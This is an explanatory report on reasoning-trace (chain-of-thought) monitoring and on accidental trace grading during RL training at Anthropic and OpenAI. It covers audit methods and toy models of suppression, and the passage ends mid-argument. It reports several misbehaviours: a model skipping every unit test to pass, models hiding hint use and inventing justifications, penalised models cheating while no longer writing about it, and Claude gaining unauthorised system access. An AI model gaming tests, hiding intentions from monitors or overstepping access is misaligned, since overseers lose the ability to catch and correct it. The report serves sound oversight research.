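# What a training-process error does to the trustworthiness of reasoning-trace monitoring

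## Reasoning traces, rewards and monitors

Advanced language models now commonly write out reasoning before they answer a question or take an action. In reasoning-trace monitoring, developers read this text, usually with the help of a second model, to catch cheating, deception and other misbehaviour. The technical literature mostly calls the text a "chain of thought", which means the same as "reasoning trace" or "trace".

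Reasoning-trace monitoring depends on limiting what training rewards. Developers reward models for good results but mostly avoid rewarding or punishing the trace itself, because that could teach a model to write traces that look good whatever it goes on to do. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had both scored some traces by accident, which became known in 2026. Judging the damage from such an error requires knowing how rewards change a model and how informative its traces were to begin with.

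### How a reward changes a model

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token and picks one. It first learns to do this by predicting human writing. Developers then train reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o3-mini or DeepSeek's R1, with reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, each attempt receives a score, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring attempts more probable.

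An episode is one attempt. It contains the trace, any actions (such as opening a file or running a command) and the final output. A grader computes the score, which is called the reward. For a maths problem, the grader can be a few lines of code that compare the answer with the known one. Where quality is harder to check, the grader is often another language model with instructions about what to look for.

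A widely used algorithm, group relative policy optimization, has the model attempt the same task several times and compares the attempts with one another. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) gives a simplified version. For responses y₁ to y_G to a prompt q, with mean reward μ and standard deviation σ, each response gets an "advantage":

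A(yᵢ) = (R(yᵢ) − μ) / σ

The algorithm then moves the weights in the direction

(1/G) Σ A(yᵢ) ∇ log π(yᵢ | q)

where π(yᵢ | q) is the probability that the model gives to the whole response. Suppose a model tries a problem eight times and gets it right twice, for a reward of 1 each time and 0 otherwise. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct response has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update makes the two correct responses more probable and the six wrong ones less so.

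The response includes the trace, even though the grader in this example scored only the answer. Every token in a response gets the same credit. *RISE* (2026) points out that the update therefore does not distinguish a helpful reasoning step from an irrelevant or harmful one, so rewarding only the answer still changes traces a good deal.

For monitoring, it matters which features of an episode the reward depends on. Suppose two episodes have identical outputs, but only one trace mentions a shortcut. A grader that sees only outputs gives both the same reward. A grader that also sees the traces may give a lower reward to the episode that mentions the shortcut, and training will then favour traces that don't mention shortcuts. This push toward some kinds of text and away from others is called optimization pressure.

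### What a monitor sees

A coding task from OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) shows what different parts of an episode reveal. The model receives a half-finished code repository and an instruction to make all the unit tests pass. These are small programs that check whether pieces of the code work. The designers want working code, but a model can also satisfy the instruction by tampering with the tests. This is an example of reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way the designers did not intend.

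In one episode, the trace begins "To skip all tests" and describes a function that would do so. The model then carries out this plan by adding three lines to `conftest.py`, a configuration file for the testing tool. These lines skip every test with the message "Skipping all tests due to unimplemented BuildTool", so the repository's tests no longer fail.

Someone who checked only for failing tests would think the job was done. Anyone who opens the file can see that no test will run. But programmers sometimes skip tests for a component that nobody has written yet, and that is the excuse in the message. The edit is also only three lines, which are easy to miss in a large change. The trace removes the doubt about purpose because it contains the plan to skip every test, in plain English.

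A monitor is a person or, more often, a model that reads such material and flags what looks wrong. The developer can then block the action, substitute a safer one or send the case to a human. OpenAI used GPT-4o, an ordinary chat model, with a simple prompt to monitor a stronger reasoning model during training, and compared a monitor that saw only actions with one that also saw traces. The monitor with traces caught almost everything the other did, and far more. The practice has since spread. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes it as typical to have one frontier agent review another's actions and reasoning text.

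OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about a model's behaviour, such as whether it cheated or relied on a particular piece of information. Monitorability depends on both the monitor and the model, because a more capable monitor gets more out of the same trace and some models write traces that are harder to use. Across 13 evaluations, OpenAI found that reading traces worked better than reading actions and outputs alone in almost every setting.

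*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes monitorability from faithfulness, which is how accurately a trace describes the computation behind the answer. The coding example shows why the two are different, since a monitor can catch the three-line trick even if the trace leaves out much of the computation behind it.

### Why developers leave traces ungraded

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the AI Security Institute and elsewhere, gives the standard argument for monitoring reasoning traces. Training rewards outputs for looking helpful and harmless. If the reward depends only on results, the trace doesn't have to look that way, and training shapes it only through its contribution to a high-scoring answer. A trace can therefore contain things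 that the model has learned to keep out of its outputs, including an intention to misbehave.

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) provides some direct evidence of this difference. It planted hints in questions given to open-weight reasoning models (models that anyone can download). A keyword search found an acknowledgement of the hint in 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of visible answers. Keyword search is a crude test, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of 59 percentage points.

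Once a grader scores the trace, training pushes the trace to look good, just as it does the output, and the reason for trusting the trace more than the output no longer holds. In 2025 OpenAI advised developers against strong pressure of this kind, after an experiment in which models penalized for suspicious traces kept cheating but stopped writing about it. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, proposes a norm that developers should, all else equal, prefer not to train traces to "look nice". It also declines to recommend that companies publish their models' traces, because public readers would create pressure to tidy them up.

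The norm against grading reasoning traces rules out some potentially useful training, as its supporters admit. Some researchers want to score reasoning steps on purpose, a technique called process supervision, because it might teach models to reason more safely and would help on tasks whose results are hard to check. Korbak and colleagues allow that a large gain in alignment could justify a small loss of monitorability. They also say that nobody has a good understanding of how much training pressure on traces, and what kinds, would significantly reduce monitorability. A company that grades traces by accident applies this pressure without having planned to test its effects.

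### Necessity and propensity

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why a reasoning trace should contain useful information, and one is more robust than the other.

Necessity comes from the Transformer, the design behind nearly all frontier models. A Transformer computes each token by passing information upward through a fixed stack of layers. A result from a late layer can return to an early one only if the model writes it as a token and reads it back in. Any sufficiently long chain of reasoning must therefore go through the written text, much as most people need paper to multiply two six-digit numbers. This guarantees that the trace of a hard task contains information that the model uses. A reader may still be unable to understand it, although models learn from human writing and by default use words in their ordinary senses.

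Propensity is a model's tendency to write its reasoning down even when it could manage without doing so. This tendency can expose misbehaviour that would otherwise go unseen, but Korbak and colleagues do not consider it robust. It could weaken if training penalises long traces or if the model knows it is being monitored. Skipping tests with three lines of code takes little reasoning, so the model in OpenAI's example may have stated its plan out of habit. Grading pressure would probably remove such habitual reasoning long before it removed reasoning the model needed to write down.

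Experiments mostly support the idea that traces are more informative when a model needs them to reach its answer. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gave models maths problems that they had failed ten times out of ten, along with clues to the answers. Some clues stated the answer outright, while others took work to use, such as a sum buried in a software changelog. METR counted a clue as requiring a trace if the model, when answering without reasoning first, gave the clue's solution a probability of 1% or less. Among 21,272 episodes with such clues, METR found three in which a model plausibly neither showed its steps nor mentioned the clue. In a 2026 replication of related work on eleven models, Arav Dhoot similarly found that models followed simple hints without acknowledging them at well above the baseline rate,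 but did so at close to the baseline rate when the hints required computation.

However, a model may need its trace for the task but not for what the monitor is looking for. In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) tested this with a difficult medical diagnosis task, keeping only cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of answering correctly without a trace. They then compared how often it succeeded with and without a given fact about the patient. The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers and a clinical attribute at least 24%, yet the traces almost never mentioned either influence. For example, a model might need the trace to convert laboratory values but take the patient's age into account in a single unwritten step.

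This fits METR's result, because METR's harder clues themselves took several steps to work out. Bürger and colleagues suggest that traces become monitorable when the monitored property itself requires enough consecutive steps. If they are right, monitors are more likely to catch an elaborate sabotage plan than a subtle bias.

### What traces already left out

Reasoning traces were already incomplete in models that predate the errors disclosed in 2026. The best-known figures come from a study that Anthropic published in April 2025. Its researchers gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 multiple-choice questions that included a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured answer A. They selected the cases where the model had used the hint and checked whether the trace mentioned it. Claude's traces did so 25% of the time and R1's 39%. For a more troubling group of hints, which included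 a statement that the model had gained unauthorized access to the answer, the figures were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. R1's figures have proved hard to reproduce, and they vary with the model used to judge the traces. The omissions were not simply due to brevity, since the traces that left out the hint were on average substantially longer than those that mentioned it.

When Anthropic gave an earlier version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet more training on results, using hard maths and coding problems, the share of faithful traces rose at first and then levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. In a further experiment, the researchers rewarded wrong answers that matched a planted hint. The models learned to exploit the hints in over 99% of cases, but in most of the test scenarios their traces mentioned this less than 2% of the time. The traces often contained an invented justification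 for the wrong answer.

These results are a reason not to take traces at their word, but they do not translate directly into missed misbehaviour. Anthropic noted that its questions were too easy to require a trace, so the study mainly tested whether models tend to disclose their reasoning, and barely tested whether they have to when a task requires a trace. METR got the same results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, within error, and then ran a more practical test of whether another model could tell from the trace and output that Claude had used a clue, whether or not Claude acknowledged it. The detector caught 99.3% of clue use and wrongly flagged about 4% of the episodes in which Claude had solved the problem by itself. It caught 99% even when the clues were so simple that Claude never needed a trace to understand them.

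A developer that finds its graders have been reading traces therefore can't compare against a time when monitoring was perfect. Jeffrey G. Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, also expect OpenAI's models to become harder to monitor through their traces as they scale, even without a grading mistake. The question is how much less reliable such a mistake makes monitoring that was already imperfect.

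## How graders came to see the reasoning at Anthropic and OpenAI

Trace exposure is an error in which a grader that should see only a model's outputs or actions also sees the model's reasoning trace. Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed exposures in at least ten models. The share of training episodes with exposed traces ranged from under 0.01% to about 8%. Anthropic kept finding new sources of exposure after it thought it had removed almost all of them.

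### Early cases at Anthropic

Confusion about policy seems to have caused the earliest known exposure, in Claude Opus 4. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* says that Anthropic had unclear priorities about whether to avoid training against traces. The matter came to light through a pilot report on the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Opus 4, which Anthropic (2025) finalised on 26 October. The company acknowledged that its training had probably discouraged the model from revealing harmful information in its traces. It also said that its staff had misunderstood one another about this, which became clear only when METR, the report's outside reviewer, asked. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) followed two days after the report.

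An engineer checking the training code for bugs could easily have overlooked this exposure because no clear rule prohibited it.

The next case was a technical error that Anthropic disclosed in February 2026 in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a public document about the model's abilities and safety tests. Redwood Research says the error affected less than 0.01% of samples, most of them near the end of training. It thinks that even so few samples could plausibly have influenced the model's behaviour because they came so late.

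### The Mythos Preview error

Anthropic disclosed a far larger error on 7 April 2026, in a report on its new model Claude Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), reward code had access to the trace in about 8% of the model's reinforcement learning episodes. These episodes all came from training on computer use through a graphical interface, office tasks, and a small set of STEM environments.

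The same error had affected the training of Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Opus 4.6 therefore had two exposures, and Anthropic reported the small one two months before the other. Redwood Research argues that the small exposure should have prompted Anthropic to rework its development process, at least enough to stop traces from reaching graders again.

How much an exposure matters depends on the grader. Some graders are simple code. If a task is to rename a file, the code can check whether a file with the new name exists, and the trace won't affect the score. But Anthropic says that in some cases the exposed traces also reached preference models, which learn from comparisons to predict which of two responses people would prefer. Such a model may well give a lower score if the trace includes a plan to cut corners. Anthropic accepts that the error would have applied some supervision to the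 traces, and said in April that it did not know whether this had significantly changed Mythos Preview's reasoning. In the public version of its report, Anthropic describes the cause only as a technical error, and it removed some text from that passage to protect intellectual property.

Anthropic named another exception to its practice of not training against traces. It had trained Mythos Preview to imitate some transcripts based on earlier models' work, which it had selected using filters that had access to the traces. This process involves no reward, but the filters can still keep certain traces out of the new model's training data.

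### The August figures

Anthropic revised its estimates in a Risk Report. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that it came out on 14 August 2026 and covered the period to 15 July. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes the new figures for the percentage of episodes that had exposed traces and that Anthropic then trained on. They were 5.1% for Mythos Preview, 2.7% for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, 1.4% for Opus 4.7, 0.27% for Opus 4.8 and 0.2% for Opus 4.6.

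As thezvi points out, these are lower bounds. Anthropic admitted that it had believed almost all sources of exposure were gone, then found more through further analysis. According to a news summary carried by the brokerage Webull, new controls are meant to bring the share below 0.1%.

The April and August figures are hard to compare. Mythos Preview's share fell from about 8% in April to 5.1% in August, which is odd if Anthropic had been finding more sources. Most likely, the figures count different things. The April figure covers all the reinforcement learning episodes that the error affected, while the August figure covers only those that Anthropic trained on. Developers do not always train on every episode they generate. In group relative policy optimization, for example, a set of attempts that all get the same score has no effect on the weights, so a developer may drop it.

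The estimate for Opus 4.6 went up. The error that Anthropic disclosed in February affected less than 0.01% of samples, and the August figure is at least twenty times as high. That is still far below the 8% that Redwood Research at one point gives for Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Anthropic gave the 8% figure only for Mythos Preview.

### OpenAI's language-model graders

The details of OpenAI's error come from Redwood Research, whose staff read an early draft of OpenAI's post about it and discussed it with the company. The affected graders were language models that read a transcript of the episode and produced a score that fed into the reward. In part of the reinforcement learning for several recent models, the transcript included the model's reasoning trace.

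GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Instant were among these models. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of episodes. Redwood Research could not tell whether this meant 1.5% of all the model's reinforcement learning or of only a portion, and assumed the former to be cautious. The number of episodes is also not public, because OpenAI treats the scale of its training as commercially sensitive.

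The error surprised people who followed the subject closely. When Redwood Research criticised Anthropic over Mythos Preview, it praised OpenAI for seemingly having kept this kind of pressure off its models' reasoning traces, and said it had heard that some OpenAI staff were working hard on this. OpenAI found such errors in its own past training only after it built a system to look for them.

### Why the error is easy to make

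Developers train a model in many environments, each with a task, the tools the model may use and a grader. The software that runs an episode has to keep the trace, because the algorithm needs every token the model wrote when it updates the weights. The grader should get everything it needs to judge the work, but not the trace, so a piece of code has to separate the trace from what the grader receives.

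Suppose a team builds an environment in which the model edits spreadsheets, and uses a language model to grade the results. The grader needs information about which cells changed, so the team sends it the full record of the episode, including the reasoning trace. Good spreadsheets get high scores and bad ones get low scores. The model improves and nothing crashes, so the team has no obvious reason to look at the grader's input again.

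Each additional environment is another chance to make this mistake. If each environment has a probability p of containing it, independently of the others, the probability that at least one of k environments does is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. If we assume, for illustration, a 1% chance per environment and 200 environments, that probability is 87%, so care by individual teams may not be enough to prevent it.

Redwood Research suspects that something like this happened at Anthropic. In its account, many groups were building environments in parallel, any of them could expose traces by mistake, and nobody was directly responsible for preventing this. Redwood calls this wild speculation, and Anthropic has not published a cause detailed enough to check it against. The Mythos Preview error was confined to three areas, which fits the idea that the fault lay in code that only some environments used. It also fits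 a single bug in a component that those environments shared, which would be little evidence about coordination between teams. Anthropic later discovered further sources of exposure, which is better evidence for Redwood's account because one bug would not explain them.

Anthropic checked its environments before training, but for other problems. According to Anthropic, the checks looked for opportunities for reward hacking and for mismatches between a task's instructions and its reward. They caught many faults and missed some. An environment that showed the grader the reasoning trace could pass both checks, since its instructions and reward may agree and leave no room for cheating. Anthropic also monitored episodes during training for bad behaviour by the model, but an episode with an exposed trace need not contain any. The mistake is in what the grader received, which someone reading only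 the episode could not see.

Errors that do not interrupt anyone's work can last a long time. The same August report disclosed that from May 2025 until April 2026, Anthropic had failed to run its biological-weapons filters on some contractors' conversations with its models. thezvi explains that the traffic was labeled as internal use and puts the total at about 133 million exchanges.

Redwood Research cautions against judging all of Anthropic's safety work by the exposures, since Anthropic's risk report relied little on the monitorability of traces and the company is probably more careful with what it does rely on. In April, Anthropic said it did not think the errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security posed significant risks with Mythos Preview, but that this standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable models.

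### Scanning past runs

A developer that keeps records of its training can search them for exposures automatically, as OpenAI did. One simple method is to search the text the grader received in each episode for long passages from that episode's trace. Because the trace is already on file, the scan does not need a general way to recognize reasoning. It would miss cases where the grader received a summary or paraphrase of the trace, so a more thorough scan would also have a language model read some of the grader inputs.

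A scan can only find problems in the records it covers. Anthropic learned this in 2026 while searching for a different fault, which had connected Claude to the internet during cybersecurity tests that were supposed to be offline. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The AI agent it used to find the relevant transcripts had missed a set containing a fourth incident. Anthropic noticed the missing transcripts in August while assembling material for METR.

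It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. It first picked out the 9.2 million, or about 2%, that showed simple signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude then reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

The same design would suit trace exposure. A developer could run text matching, which takes little compute, on every episode and then read the flagged ones more closely. It could test the scan by checking whether it finds the known incidents again, and also by planting some exposed episodes in the records to see how many it detects.

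### Reading a random sample

Reading a random sample of grader inputs requires no special software. Redwood Research argues that 100 of them would probably have revealed the Mythos Preview error. The arithmetic supports this. If a fraction f of episodes is exposed, a randomly chosen episode is clean with probability 1 − f, and n independently chosen episodes are all clean with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. The probability of finding at least one exposed episode is therefore

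1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If f = 0.08 and n = 100, the probability of missing the error is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 0.02%. With the same n and f = 0.0001, the upper limit for the small Opus 4.6 error, the probability of missing it is about 99%. Most of the disclosed errors have values of f between these two.

| Share of episodes exposed | Chance that 100 samples include one | Samples for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
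| 8% (Mythos Preview, April figure) | 99.98% | 36 |
| 2.7% (Fable 5 and Mythos 5) | 94% | 110 |
| 1.5% (GPT-5.4 Thinking) | 78% | 199 |
| 0.27% (Opus 4.8) | 24% | about 1,100 |
| 0.1% (Anthropic's reported target) | 10% | about 3,000 |
| 0.01% (first Opus 4.6 error, at most) | 1% | about 30,000 |

For small faults, the number of samples in the last column is roughly 3/f, which is also the number of clean samples a developer needs before it can claim that exposure is below f. If Anthropic wanted to show by sampling alone, with 95% confidence, that exposure had fallen below 0.1%, it would have to check about 3,000 grader inputs and find no reasoning in any of them.

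The formula assumes that the reader recognises every exposure. Redwood Research notes that the reader would need to know that traces were not supposed to be in the inputs, which may have been unclear at Anthropic. If the reader notices only half of the exposed inputs, f is effectively halved.

A developer can do much better by choosing where to sample. Exposure usually comes from the code of a particular environment, so it tends to affect many episodes in that environment and none in others. Reading a few grader inputs from every environment will catch such a fault, even in an environment that supplies a tiny part of the training. Redwood Research also suggests paying special attention to influential parts of training, such as the end. If the small Opus 4.6 error had affected exactly 0.01% of episodes, all in the final 1% of training, it would have affected 1% of the episodes in that part,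 and 100 random samples from it would have had a 63% chance of finding the error.

Sampling is harder before a developer has trained anything, because the developer may not yet have a representative set of episodes. But the large error was already present in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, so an audit of those models could have protected Mythos Preview. Redwood Research estimates that noticing the error there would have taken one person a few hours, and that setting up a fairly reliable process for catching faulty environments before training would have taken a couple of person-weeks. Redwood made these estimates without knowledge of Anthropic's systems, but they would have to be too low by a very large factor for the work to be expensive compared with training a frontier model.

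### Changing only the trace

A grader may receive the trace and ignore it. To find out whether the trace affects the score, Redwood Research proposes taking random episodes, changing only the trace, and running the grader again. If the score changes, the reward depends on the trace. The test can run automatically on a large scale without anyone needing to know how the grader works or read its input.

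Swapping a few words in the trace for synonyms may not change the score, even if the grader would penalize an admission of cheating. A tester might therefore delete the trace, replace it with one from another episode, or insert a sentence in which the model says it will skip the hard part of the task. The inserted sentence is closest to what a monitor needs to detect, so a lower score after that change would be the most worrying result.

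Language-model graders can give different scores to exactly the same input, so the tester also has to score the original episode repeatedly and check whether changing the trace moves the score by more than this variation would explain. Smaller effects take more scores to detect. By the standard formula for comparing two averages, detecting a shift of one tenth of the standard deviation of the grader's scores on the same input takes about 1,600 scores with the original trace and as many with the altered one, for an 80% chance of success at the usual 5% significance level. A shift of one hundredth of the standard deviation takes a hundred times as many.

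Graders made of ordinary code usually give the same score every time, so a single changed score proves that the trace affects the score. An unchanged score proves much less because, for example, code that searches the whole record for the correct answer changes its score only if the tester adds or removes that answer.

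## How a small leak acts on a model during training

Mythos Preview had a larger share of exposed episodes than GPT-5.4 Thinking, but this does not show that its traces changed more. If exposed graders score 8% of one model's episodes, and one trace in a thousand contains something that lowers the score by 0.01 points, the average penalty is 0.0000008 points per episode. If a second model has only 1.5% exposure, but one trace in fifty lowers the score by 0.2 points, its average penalty is 0.00006 points, 75 times as much.

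The total pressure against a particular kind of statement is roughly a product of four factors:

pressure = e × m × d × N

Here e is the share of episodes with an exposed grader, m is how often a trace contains the statement, d is how much the statement then lowers the reward, and N is the number of episodes in the training run. Training penalises the statement e × m × N times. Anthropic and OpenAI have published estimates of e, but the other three factors matter just as much.

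### Where the trace enters the update

Let c be the trace and o the output that a model writes in response to a task q. Reinforcement learning moves the weights in the direction that raises the expected reward R:

∇J = E[R ∇ log π(c, o | q)]

In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) write the update this way, with the trace and output tokens in a single sequence, although the reward in their experiments depends only on the output.

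Now suppose that an exposed grader subtracts d points whenever the trace contains a certain statement. The reward becomes r(q, o) − x·d·s(c), where r is the ordinary reward for the output, x is 1 in exposed episodes and 0 in others, and s is 1 if the trace contains the statement and 0 if it doesn't. Substituting this into the update gives

∇J = E[r(q, o) ∇ log π(c, o | q)] − d · E[x s(c) ∇ log π(c | q)]

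The first term would exist even without the error. The second exists only because of the exposure, and it involves only the probability of the trace. Because the penalty is the same whatever the model outputs, its effects on the output that follows a given trace average out to zero. The penalty therefore makes traces containing the statement less probable, but does not directly discourage the behaviour the statement describes.

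The first term can also change how often the statement appears. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that any trait one can read off a model's text follows the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. If ω is the factor by which an update multiplies the probability of a response, the change in the trait's average level is

Δ(average of s) = Cov(ω, s)

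A statement becomes rarer if the responses that contain it tend to lose probability, whatever the reason. It can also spread without earning any reward itself if it tends to appear in responses that score well. Soubki and colleagues tested the equation by training a small language model on arithmetic questions that came with a suggested answer, rewarding only correct answers. The equation closely tracked the change in how much incorrect suggestions swayed the model.

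A correlation between a penalized statement and better outputs can outweigh the penalty from a small leak. With 1.5% exposure and a penalty of 0.1 points, making the statement lowers the reward by 0.0015 points on average. If responses with the statement earn 0.002 points more on average because their outputs are better, the statement will become more common despite the leak.

### A toy model of a fading statement

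The following toy model is an illustration and does not come from the published work, though its equation has the same form as one in *Rate or Fate?* by Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026). A model mentions some fact in its trace with probability m. The mention has no effect on the output, but it lowers the reward by d points in the share e of episodes where the grader is exposed to the trace. The expected reward is then a constant minus e·d·m.

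Reinforcement learning doesn't adjust m directly. It adjusts weights, represented here by a single number z, the log-odds ln(m/(1 − m)). Raising z by a small amount raises m by m(1 − m) times that amount, so the gradient of the expected reward with respect to z is −e·d·m(1 − m). If η is how far one episode moves z per point of reward, then on average each episode changes z by

dz/dt = −η e d m(1 − m)

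and multiplying by m(1 − m) again gives the change in the mention rate:

dm/dt = −η e d m²(1 − m)²

When m is small, the factor (1 − m)² is close to 1 and the solution is simple:

m(t) = m₀ / (1 + η e d m₀ t)

The rate at which the model makes a statement halves after about 1/(η e d m₀) episodes. Each penalised mention reduces that rate by roughly the same proportion, ηd, whether the statement is rare or fairly common. But training has fewer chances to penalise a rare statement, so if a statement starts out a hundred times rarer, its rate takes about a hundred times as long to halve.

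The table gives exact solutions for 1.5% exposure and ηd = 0.01, an arbitrary value at which one penalised mention lowers a small mention rate by about 1%.

| Mention rate at the start | Episodes until it halves | Penalised mentions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 32,000 | 177 |
| 10% | 77,000 | 81 |
| 1% | 680,000 | 70 |
| 0.1% | 6.7 million | 69 |

A different ηd would change all the numbers of episodes but not their ratios. The pattern partly helps monitoring, because a leak would remove everyday remarks about cutting corners well before it removed a rare statement about, say, wanting to avoid oversight, if the grader penalised both equally. But a grader might well penalise the rare statement much more heavily, and a hundredfold difference in d would cancel a hundredfold difference in m.

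The toy model also treats each kind of statement separately, whereas a real language model uses the same weights for all of them. Suppose a common statement appears in 10% of traces and a rare one in 0.1%, and both get the same penalty. If a tenth of each change in the common statement's log-odds carries over to the rare one, the rare statement at first declines about ten times as fast as it would alone. This effect weakens as the common statement disappears. If the whole change carries over, the rare statement's frequency roughly halves in 77,000 episodes, the time the common one takes to halve, instead of the 6.7 million it would take alone.

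How much carries over probably depends on what the model learns. "Don't mention skipping tests" would transfer to few other statements, while "keep the trace looking good" would transfer to nearly all of them. *Physics of RL* gives some theoretical support for the idea that the more general lesson can prevail. In its toy model, reasoning about how to obtain reward can come to dominate even if it is initially very rare, provided that the training is diverse enough, and the rarer it is at the start, the more diversity is needed. That model concerns reward-seeking, not hiding things in a trace, so it only suggests that exposures spread over many kinds of task might teach a broader lesson than the same number in one kind.

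### Does a weak penalty always win in the end?

In the toy model, making e or d smaller slows the decline, but the mention rate still heads toward zero if training continues long enough. Rad and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about graders that make mistakes. They describe a grader by J, the share of good responses it rewards minus the share of bad responses it rewards. In their equations, the proportion of bad responses falls toward zero whenever J is above zero, and the grader's noise mainly affects how long this takes. They also trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python with artificially corrupted rewards, and its accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when J was negative.

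A grader that only slightly prefers traces without a certain statement is like a checker with J barely above zero. Over many episodes, its random errors tend to cancel, while the slight preference accumulates.

This result assumes that nothing counteracts the leak. Many training methods also penalize the model for moving away from a reference model, usually the same model before reinforcement learning. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard objective as the expected reward minus β times a measure of the distance between the two models. If we add that penalty to the toy model, the decline stops when the log-odds have fallen by e·d/β. With 1.5% exposure and d = 0.1, a β of 0.01 would limit the fall in the odds of a mention to 14%, however long training ran. A β of 0.001 would allow a fall of 78%. How much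 a weak leak could do therefore depends heavily on whether the affected models were trained with such a penalty, and how strong it was.

### How GRPO can enlarge a tiny penalty

So far d has been the raw number of points lost. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) divides by the standard deviation of a group's rewards, which can make the size of d almost irrelevant.

Suppose eight attempts at a task all succeed and would each earn 1 point. Without a leak, their rewards are identical and the group has no effect on the weights. With a leak, a remark in one trace lowers that attempt's reward by 0.001 points. The mean is then 0.999875 and the standard deviation is about 0.00033, so the attempt with the remark gets an advantage of −2.65 and each of the others gets +0.38. A penalty of a full point would produce exactly the same advantages, because multiplying the penalty by a thousand also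 multiplies the standard deviation by a thousand.

If four attempts succeed and four fail, the same kind of remark matters far less. The standard deviation is then about 0.5, nearly all of it from the difference between right and wrong answers. Even if the remark takes 0.01 points off a successful attempt, ten times as much as before, that attempt gets an advantage of +0.985 and the other successful ones get +1.005.

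Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove a general version for rewards that take two values. If k of G attempts get the higher reward, the update equals √(k(G − k))/G times the difference between the average direction that favours the higher-scoring attempts and the average direction that favours the lower-scoring ones. The multiplier is 0.33 when eight attempts split seven to one and 0.5 when they split evenly. So a group in which the only difference is one minor remark in one trace can have a multiplier about two-thirds as large as that of a group split evenly between right and wrong answers.

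Groups whose outputs all score the same are common in some kinds of training. Bay and Yearick calculate from the measured difficulty of 215,608 maths problems that 44% of groups of eight would be all correct or all incorrect. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards such groups. But a filter that discards only groups whose scores are exactly equal would keep a group in which an exposed grader had deducted a thousandth of a point from only some of the outputs.

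Some other algorithms give small reward differences little weight. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) shows that with plain reward maximisation, and with the older algorithm PPO, a task contributes almost nothing to the update when its rewards barely vary. The usual optimiser, Adam, rescales the whole update but leaves such tasks negligible relative to the others. Another variant of GRPO, Dr. GRPO, omits the division by the standard deviation, so in the example with eight successes the remark would get an advantage of −0.000875 instead of −2.65. According to the appendix to *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), when rewards are 0 or 1, the division multiplies the advantage by nearly 3 for a single success in a group of eight, and by up to 10 in groups of 64 to 128. For a penalty of 0.001, the factor is about 3,000.

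A case outside safety research shows how this can happen with ordinary rewards. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, a 2026 paper on training language models to recommend items, considers rewards equal to the share of human respondents who named an item. If 40 people responded and only one attempt in a group hits an item that any of them named, that attempt gets the same advantage whether one person named the item or all 40 did. A reward of 1/40 then has the same effect as a reward of 1, a fortyfold enlargement that the paper describes as a worst case. One model's training broke down under this reward after about 850 steps, while another trained normally after the researchers added a control on length.

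Noise in the scores limits the effect. If a language-model grader's scores for equally good work have a standard deviation of 0.1 points, a penalty of 0.001 points shifts the advantage by only about 0.01. Li and colleagues point out that dividing by the standard deviation then enlarges the noise. When they removed this division from training with a learned reward model, the trained model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of how well models follow instructions, rose from 48.7% to 52.6%. Removing it made little difference on maths problems with right-or-wrong rewards. GRPO implementations also commonly add a small constant to the standard deviation before dividing, which prevents penalties much smaller than the constant from being enlarged.

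A small effect from a grader that sees the reasoning trace is thus most dangerous when the grader reacts consistently and the outputs' scores are otherwise tied. Averaging the grader's reaction over all episodes could hide this, since the same 0.001 points might matter thousands of times more in one group than in another. But the division doesn't make a rare statement appear more often. If a model makes a statement in 0.1% of traces, fewer than 1% of its groups of eight will contain it.

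### A weak effect in a very large run

Redwood Research argues that, because frontier training is so large, even a leak too weak for OpenAI to detect might have damaged monitorability. In its hypothetical case, GPT-5.4 Thinking refers to power-seeking goals in 0.1% of the affected episodes, and the grader lowers the reward only in those. Since the affected grader scored 1.5% of episodes, 0.0015% of all episodes would carry a penalty.

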